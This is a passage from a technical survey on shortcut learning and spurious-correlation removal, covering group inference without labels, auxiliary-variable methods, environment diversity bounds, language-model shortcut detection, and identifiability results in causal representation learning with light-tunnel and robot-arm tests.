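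EIIL can also work on photographs. In the Waterbirds data set, birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and most training images show the bird in its usual habitat. EIIL raised accuracy in the worst group from 60.3% to 78.7%, while group DRO reached 84.6% using the true group labels. EIIL worked better when the reference model was only partly trained, probably because networks learn easy features such as the background first.

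### Assuming that the shortcut comes first

Several other methods use a first model's behaviour to find the examples where a shortcut fails. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Learning from Failure trains a biased and an unbiased model together, and uses their relative losses to set each example's weight. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) instead compares each example's representation with the average for each class, and assigns the example to the minority group if it is closer to another class's average than to its own.

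Each method replaces the missing labels with an assumption:

| Method | How it forms groups or weights | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| EIIL | Division that most violates invariance for a reference model | The reference model relies mainly on the spurious feature |
| Just Train Twice | Errors of a first model | The errors are cases where the shortcut fails, not wrongly labelled or merely difficult cases |
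| Learning from Failure | Relative losses of two models | The biased model picks up the spurious feature and not the cause |
| *Let Samples Speak* | Nearest class average | The spurious feature is strong enough to determine which average is nearest |

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for when a linear model favours the spurious feature. Let the label y and the spurious attribute a each be +1 or −1, and let them agree with probability α. The input contains the two numbers β_c y and β_s a, where β_c and β_s are the strengths of the proper and spurious features. If both weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes them in proportion to β_c and β_s(2α − 1), because 2α − 1 is the average of a × y. The spurious weight therefore grows faster at first when

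β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

The attribute has to be only a little over 11% stronger than the proper feature if it agrees with 95% of the labels, but more than twice as strong if it agrees with 75%. In simulations, the model's behaviour changed at the predicted threshold. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar result for an exclusive-or task.

However, the inequality does not depend on which feature causes the label, so a strong, simple cause would also come first, as colour does in MCOLOR.

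Good benchmark results without group labels are therefore compatible with the impossibility theorem. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) presents a method that uses no group labels for training or validation. The method is competitive with one that retrains the last layer using such labels, and beats it on a language inference task. But researchers chose these benchmarks because ordinary networks fail on them by learning the spurious feature, which is when the hidden assumptions hold.

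Many supposedly label-free methods still use some labels. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out that methods that avoid group labels in training have still needed them in validation to specify which biases to address. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), all but one of the correction methods compared require group labels. Labelling also becomes harder with several shortcuts, because each combination of class and attribute values is a separate group, so two classes and five yes-or-no attributes make 64 groups.

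### Time, place and other auxiliary information

Lin and colleagues propose a method, ZIN, that uses an auxiliary variable Z instead of environment labels. Z is recorded with each example and might be the date or location of a photograph. A small network ρ divides the examples into environments using Z alone. The penalty for a division is how much better separate classifiers for each environment would perform than a shared one. ρ is trained to maximize this penalty, while the representation is trained to keep it small.

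With H for entropy, the method needs two conditions:

- Once the causes are known, no division based on Z adds information about the label: H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ.
- For each spurious feature, at least one division does add information: H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) is greater than zero by some fixed amount.

The method can discard a true cause if the first condition fails, and keep a spurious feature if the second fails. Lin and colleagues prove that, given some further assumptions, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for selecting the right features from a list. They extend the positive result to linear mixtures of features, but give no guarantee for deep networks.

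EIIL violates the first condition because it uses each example's label to choose its group. Groups chosen this way can make even a true cause look unstable, as happened in the example when the reference model relied on X₁.

A simulation shows what happens when each condition fails. Every example has two map coordinates, and the spurious correlation changes only along the second. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across four test environments.

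| Information used to infer environments | First condition | Second condition | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | holds | holds | 77.25 |
| Second coordinate | holds | holds | 77.21 |
| First coordinate | holds | fails | 16.84 |
| Input features | fails | holds | 25.99 |
| Input features and label | fails | holds | 58.85 |

The conditions are harder to check on real data. One task was to detect smiling in celebrity photographs where most of the women smiled and most of the men did not. Ordinary training had a worst-case accuracy of 47.6%. Using seven other annotations as Z, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", raised this to 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. But one of the seven was "high cheekbones". Smiling raises the cheeks, so this annotation may partly be an effect of the label, which would violate the first condition.

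Another task was to classify land cover from satellite data, with Africa held out for testing. Accuracy on Africa was 58.3% with ordinary training, 62.5% with climate as Z and 66.1% with location as Z. Lin and colleagues attribute the smaller gain with climate to climate carrying information about land cover. Choosing Z therefore still requires knowing that it is neither a direct cause nor an effect of the label, although the rest of the causal graph can remain unknown.

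### How different the environments must be

Environment labels do not help if the environments are too similar. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study how much they must differ when the labels are available. Their input has d dimensions, of which k are invariant and determine the label up to noise. The other d − k are effects of the label:

X_sp = μ_e Y + noise

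The vector μ_e gives the strength of each effect in environment e. The diversity of the environments, γ, measures how far each spurious feature's expected value varies between environments when the invariant features are held fixed. It is the largest of these gaps, averaged over the invariant features as a root mean square.

Two environments can differ greatly in the strength of each spurious feature and still leave a combination of those features looking invariant. Suppose two spurious features have strengths (1, 0) in one environment and (0, 1) in the other. Both features shift, but their sum has a strength of 1 in both environments. A third environment with strengths (1, 1) would expose the sum as spurious, because its strength there would be 2.

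The rank condition generalises this example. The differences between the vectors μ_e must span all d − k spurious dimensions, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments. Meeting this condition is enough to identify the invariant features except in rare cases where effects cancel exactly. Fewer environments can suffice if the spurious features vary in a more restricted way. If the strengths do not vary at all, no amount of data is enough.

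The number of examples also matters. If the environments vary enough in every spurious direction, the critical number per environment is

n* ∝ k(d − k) / (m γ²)

where m is the number of environments. With fewer than half of n*, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. With more than twice n*, some method's expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/n. Halving the diversity quadruples the number of examples needed. The total across environments, m × n*, depends on diversity but not on m, so splitting the same data among more environments helps only if it increases diversity.

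Finding the invariant features may also take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search could solve from a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that solved them would also solve another problem that they assume is hard. They emphasise that this is a worst-case result and that their hardness assumption does not follow from established ones.

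The simulations mostly used four environments and 20 features, four of them invariant. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. When γ increased from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of invariant features that the method found rose from 20%, no better than choosing at random, to 100%. Increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%. These results support the claim that diversity matters, but they do not test the rank condition, which would require 17 environments for 16 spurious features.

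The image experiments are weaker evidence. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Data set | Ordinary training, low diversity | Ordinary training, high diversity | IRM, low diversity | IRM, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 54 | 76 | 61 | 84 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 76 | 89 | 82 | 90 |
| Waterbirds | 68 | 84 | 74 | 86 |

Ordinary training does not use environments, yet it gained about as much as IRM on the digits and more on the photographs. For the photographs, the "high diversity" setting removed the spurious correlation that the environments shared. The improvement may therefore come from a weaker shortcut in the training data rather than from better information about which features are invariant.

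### Language models as a source of causal knowledge

The impossibility theorem does not apply to a learner with outside knowledge, and pretrained models contain a lot of it. But Sarridis and colleagues found that scaling up vision-language models is not enough to remove their biases. Asking a language model for likely shortcuts has worked better.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to read training texts without their labels and propose surface patterns that should not matter. The model writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false, such as a test for negation words. The method keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in each of two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If this lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label, the method counts the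 pattern as a shortcut. The programs can then sort the training data into groups for retraining the classifier's last layer.

On a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. The published figure for the same kind of retraining with hand-labelled groups is 70.1%. The patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that annotators had marked, but missed "male" and "female". Worst-group accuracy was 65.1% with patterns from a language model without the later checks, and 68.2% with single words that passed the statistical checks.

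In a test on film reviews, words such as "great" correlated strongly with positive labels, but none of the 13 word patterns tested counted as a shortcut. An edit that removes "great" and keeps the review positive has to express the same opinion in another way, so the classifier's prediction hardly changes. The method therefore depends on judging whether the correct label has stayed the same, and the causal information comes from what the language models have learned about the task. In a manual check, 94 of 100 accepted edits had preserved the label.

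Such knowledge could mislead on a task like MCOLOR, where the labels follow colour but a language model would probably predict that they follow shape. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that their method misses shortcuts that a simple program cannot express, such as topic or style, and that an edit can change other properties of the text along with the pattern.

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) leave the trained model unchanged. Another model rewrites each test example with different values of the shortcut, and the method takes a weighted average of the trained model's predictions. They prove that the best shortcut-invariant predictor has this form. But the correct weights depend on the training distribution, so the trained model and unlabelled test data are not generally enough to identify them. Under additional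 assumptions, the model's own token probabilities give the weights, and they propose tests to detect when those assumptions fail.

Lopez-Paz (2026) suggests in *Against All Likelihood* that language models could also help test whether a claim holds across environments. If one large source repeats that Berlin is the capital of France and every other source contradicts it, we should reject the claim however often it appears. Lopez-Paz acknowledges, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Federica Russo, that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing the environments. An error would pass the test if all the chosen sources had copied it.

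## Recovering latent causal variables and their graph

Most deconfounding methods start from a causal graph that a researcher drew by hand. If the variables are already recorded, such as the type of each photograph and the position of its target, a method that learns the graph from data only has to find the arrows between them. It must also find the variables themselves if the data consist of pixels or text.

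### Equivalent graphs

In the sheep example, photo type G causes both the wording of the query Q and the position of the target L. Two other graphs, Q → G → L and L → G → Q, fit the same thousand photographs equally well. The middle column below gives the probability that a photograph is posed, has a query about sheep and has a central target. The last column gives the probability of a central target after someone sets the query to "sheep".

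| Graph | Posed, sheep and central | Central after setting the query |
|---|---|---|
| Q ← G → L | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Q → G → L | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Q ← G ← L | 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.36 | 0.60 |

The graphs also match on every other combination, because the only restriction each one places on the data is that Q and L are independent given G. They imply different results for the intervention, so choosing the wrong graph would give the wrong adjustment. The frequencies alone can't rule out the second graph, but we can reject it because a query written after the photograph was taken can't affect how someone took it.

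Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. The collider Q → G ← L is in a different class from the chain Q → G → L, since the collider makes Q and L independent overall. Observational data can therefore reveal the directions of some arrows but not others. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, note that methods based on conditional independence can generally recover no more than the equivalence class.

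Assumptions about the equations can narrow the set of possible graphs. LiNGAM, an older method, recovers the whole graph if every equation is linear and the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian. Hidden common causes violate the independence assumption. FCI, a standard algorithm, allows for them but again returns only a class of graphs, as Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane (2026) point out in *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding*.

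Recovering the causal graph of a real system can be difficult even when the variables are known. One test system, a light tunnel, is a box containing coloured lamps, two rotating polarisers, a camera and light sensors. A computer controls the lamps and polarisers, so researchers know the true causes. *EML-CD* (2026) tried to recover the graph of six of the tunnel's variables. One version found half of the true arrows, but half of the arrows it reported were false. After pruning with interventional data, it reported no false arrows but found only a third of the true ones. Other papers report better results on different tasks using the tunnel. *CDFM* (2026) used a network pretrained on synthetic causal systems, and *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) used 20 environments to look for the five causes of one sensor's reading among 11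 candidates.

### Why unlabelled images do not determine the variables

Suppose an image depends on two independent factors, the animal's size z₁ and the brightness of the background z₂, each with a standard normal distribution. Now define two other factors by rotating the axes by 45 degrees and flipping one of them:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal, and they determine z₁ and z₂, so a process that starts from the u factors can produce the same images with the same frequencies. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers follows one true factor. A representation that stores size and brightness separately is disentangled if the z factors are the true ones, but if the u factors are the true ones, each of its numbers mixes two factors. Unlabelled images aren't enough to determine which factors are the true ones.

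Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem arises for any set of two or more independent continuous factors. They convert each factor to a normally distributed variable, apply a rotation or reflection that mixes all of them, and convert the results back. As in the proof behind ZIN, this gives a second process that generates the same data. Compression can't resolve the ambiguity either, because the two sets of factors contain the same information about the image.

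The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that favours one solution. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that some models may naturally recover the true factors. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. Random starting values and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

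### Causal representation learning

The goal of causal representation learning is to recover latent variables Z and the causal graph connecting them from observations X = f(Z), where f is an unknown "mixing" function, such as a camera's mapping from scene to image. Most theorems assume that f is smooth and that different values of Z give different observations. Unlike the factors in the disentanglement theorem, the latent variables may cause one another.

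Even the strongest results leave some freedom. A method identifies the variables "up to permutation and rescaling" if its estimate is

Ẑ = D P Z

where P changes the order of the variables and D multiplies each one by a non-zero number. If the true variables are brightness and angle, it might return −2 × angle and 3 × brightness. A weaker guarantee allows any invertible function of each variable, such as its cube. Block identification is weaker still, because it recovers a group of variables together and may scramble them within the group. None of these guarantees provides names, so someone still has to work out which number represents the background.

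Data collected under different conditions can rule out the rotated factors. Suppose a second set of images doubles the variance of the animal's size and leaves brightness unchanged. The z factors remain independent, but u₁ and u₂ now have variances of 1.5 and a covariance of 0.5. If we know that the true factors are independent in both data sets, they can't be the u factors.

Other kinds of extra information can play the same role. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes methods that use interventions, paired views and time. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual conditions for interventions in nonlinear models. The table gives typical assumptions, some of which need further technical conditions.

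| Extra information | Typical assumptions | What the method can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on single latents, linear latent model | Gaussian noise and one intervention on each latent | Each latent and the graph |
| Interventions on single latents, nonlinear model | Two environments per latent, each cutting it off from its causes in a different way | Each latent, up to an invertible function |
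| Several environments | Unknown but sufficiently varied changes to the latents' mechanisms | The graph, with some latents mixed with their causes |
| Paired views | Two measurements that share some latents, where each measurement determines all the latents behind it | The shared latents as a block |
| Time | No effects within a time step, and a record of which latent someone changed at each step | Each latent, which may itself have several dimensions |
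| Sparsity, linear mixing | Each example uses only some latents, and the examples without any given latent together use all the others | Each latent, up to permutation and rescaling |

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, show that many such theorems rest on the same quantity, the difference in the latents' log-density between two conditions:

log p(z | a) − log p(z | a₀)

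In the example, this equals z₁²/4 minus a constant, so it depends on size alone. If two models produce the same observations in every training condition, some translation between their latents must preserve all these differences. Few translations can do this when the conditions are varied. The models also produce the same observations in a new condition exactly when the translation preserves the differences there too. Methods that remove spurious correlations need this agreement in new conditions because they have to work outside the training conditions.

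### What recent theorems require

Ng and colleagues (2025, revised April 2026) make few assumptions about the environments. Each environment may change several latents at once, nobody needs to know which ones, and the changed latents may still depend on their usual causes. The mixing function can be any smooth, invertible function. But the latent equations must have Gaussian noise and can't be linear in every environment, and the latents' distribution must vary in many independent ways.

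The method needs many environments. Their formula gives a minimum of 14 for a chain of three latents and 56 for a chain of ten. With enough environments, the method recovers the whole graph, but an estimated latent may be mixed with any of its direct causes that also directly cause all of its effects. For a latent with no effects, this includes every direct cause. In a continuous version of the sheep example, the estimate of the target's position could therefore still contain the photo type, the confounder we want to separate from it. Ng and colleagues tested the method only on simulations with three latents.

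*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) needs far fewer environments because it assumes both the mixing and the latent equations are linear. Each intervention holds an unknown set of latents fixed, so the observations vary in fewer directions. Suppose there are three latents, and one environment fixes the first while another fixes the second. The only direction of variation the two environments share belongs to the third latent.

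For every pair of latents, some environment must fix the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Six environments are enough for 20 latents if each latent is fixed in a different set of three. The number of environments required grows only with the logarithm of the number of latents. The method also needs ordinary data at two noise levels, and the ratio between the two levels must be different for each latent. It then identifies the graph and the intervention targets, as well as the latents up to permutation and rescaling.

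Lee and colleagues also show that, with n examples, the error in the estimated mixing shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. To recover the graph, the weakest arrow's strength must exceed a threshold that grows with the number of latents, so doubling that number takes about four times as much data. The paper has no experiments, and a linear mixing function poorly describes how a scene becomes a photograph.

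Xu and colleagues apply the same ideas to graphs with hidden common causes. They assume that the recorded variables follow linear equations X = BX + Z, where B holds the direct effects and Z the noise terms. A hidden common cause makes two noise terms dependent. If B stays fixed while the noise varies suitably between data sets, representation learning can recover Z up to permutation and rescaling. Because the graph has no cycles, this also determines B. Any remaining dependence between two noise terms reveals a hidden common cause. But the dependence created by two hidden causes can cancel. If U₁ and U₂ are independent normal variables with equal variance, the noise terms U₁ + U₂ and U₁ − U₂ are independent, although both causes affect both terms. The calculation is the same as in the rotation argument, and Xu and colleagues must rule out such cases by assumption.

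*Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) relaxes the common noise assumption that separate parts of an observation are independent given the latents. In a chest X-ray, the latent might be lung cancer and the noise might be how deeply the patient breathes in. If the disease affects breathing, and breathing changes several regions of the image, those regions remain dependent even among patients with the same disease state.

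If this violation is small enough, the method still recovers the latents as a group, up to an invertible function and without the noise. For larger violations, Li and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the violation. Calculating the bound requires knowing how the latents affect the observations, so a user can't calculate it from the data alone. Recovering each latent separately also requires sparse effects and either independent latents or a recorded domain variable that accounts for their dependence. The requirement on dependence is a serious restriction here, because spurious and proper features are usually dependent. On synthetic data, the method recovered the latents better than five earlier methods did.

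### Recovering a block from video

Acartürk and colleagues settle for recovering a block. Their "active block" contains every latent that some environment changes, and their theorem replaces the usual conditions on individual interventions with two conditions on the whole collection:

- The block must contain the direct causes of all its members.
- The changes in the latents' log-density must together span as many directions as the block has latents, which takes at least that many interventional environments.

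The examples must also be independent, and the number of latents must be known. The method then recovers the block up to an invertible function, with no information from other latents mixed in.

One test of the approach used images of a simulated robot arm with six joints. When the data met the stricter conditions for recovering each latent, the typical error in the estimated joint angles was between 7 and 27 degrees, depending on the joint. A supervised method trained on about 6,500 labelled poses did slightly better on four of the six joints. When trained on all the labels, the supervised method had errors between 2 and 6 degrees. The causal method used no joint angles in training, but converting its output into angles required 1,000 labelled examples.

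A second test used continuous video and violated the theorem's conditions. With a 32-number representation, the coordinates reserved for the active block explained 61% of the variation in the joint angles, compared with 23% without the causal part of the training objective. All 32 numbers together explained 67% with the causal part and 77% without it. The causal part therefore concentrated the information about the joint angles in the intended coordinates but lost some of it.

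### Tests on the light tunnel

Gamella and colleagues tested three methods on real images and sensor readings from the light tunnel. The five latent variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue lamps and the angles of the two polarisers. They chose the latents' values to fit each method's assumptions, so the main departure from theory was the use of a real camera and sensors. A supervised network could recover all five latents from the images, which shows the images contain the necessary information.

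They repeated each test with a noise-free simulator of the tunnel. The contrastive method in the table uses interventions on single latent variables, and CITRIS uses temporal sequences.

| Method and measure | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: correlation with the true latents (1 is perfect) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: R² for matching latents (1 is perfect) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
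| CITRIS: highest R² for non-matching latents (0 is perfect) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did well on simulated images but failed on real ones, where different starting values led to very different graphs. Its theory assumes a mixing function without noise, whereas the tunnel's lamps flicker and its sensors add errors. CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, so real-world noise can't be the whole explanation. Gamella and colleagues suspect that part of the system failed to train properly, but could not find the cause.

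The third method, which uses paired views, recovered the lamp colours as a block from the images and light sensors, even though the sensor readings violated one of its assumptions. It failed to recover the polariser angles from the images, although the second view was an almost perfect measurement of the angle. In all these tests, the researchers specified which latents the views shared.

Gamella and colleagues stress that only failure on the tunnel is really informative, since a method that works on such a simple system may still fail on others. They also set the causal relations between the latents, so the tests do not show whether real latents follow the assumed equations. They mostly picked methods with public code, and better tuning or network designs might have helped. Even so, the results are strong evidence that an identifiability theorem is not enough to produce a working method.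 Simulated benchmarks such as *CausalVerse* (2025), which includes physical scenes with three to seven latents, are useful for development, but the contrastive method's results show that success on simulated images may not carry over to real ones.

### Whether a block would be enough

Removing spurious correlations does not require recovering every latent separately. Suppose a block Z_C contains all the factors that the label should depend on and nothing else. If a method returns φ(Z_C), where φ is invertible, then

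P(Y | φ(Z_C)) = P(Y | Z_C)

A flexible enough classifier can therefore make the same predictions from the scrambled block as from the original factors. In the cow and camel example, it would not matter if the representation mixed the animal's shape with its size, as long as it left out the background. The classifier would not need the graph within the block either.

The right block is hard to get because the theorems do not define blocks by their relevance to the label. Acartürk and colleagues recover the block of latents that change between environments, called the active block. Suppose hospitals differ only in how readily doctors insert chest tubes for a collapsed lung. The active block would contain only the tube, but the disease is one of the tube's causes, so the first condition fails. If the severity of the disease also differs between hospitals, the block can meet the condition, but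 it then contains both the disease and the tube. Discarding the active block isn't a safe alternative, because the theorem allows the other coordinates to carry information about it.

Other theorems identify blocks of latent variables that stay invariant across environments. This is closer to the goal, but a method that keeps only factors with a constant distribution would discard the animal's shape if one region had more cows than another, just as requiring plain independence discards the cloudy patch in the X-ray example.

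Paired views are the most direct way to isolate the latent variables we want. Two photographs of the same animal against different backgrounds share the variables that describe the animal but not those that describe the background, so we keep the shared block. If both photographs show the same meadow, that block will also include the meadow. Whoever pairs the views therefore has to know which factors are irrelevant, as does anyone who uses a graph-based penalty.

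The robot experiments do not test whether a recovered block excludes a spurious factor, because Acartürk and colleagues varied only the joint angles and kept the background, lighting and cameras fixed. A direct test would correlate the background with one joint's angle during training, reverse the correlation afterwards, and measure whether predictions from the block stayed accurate.
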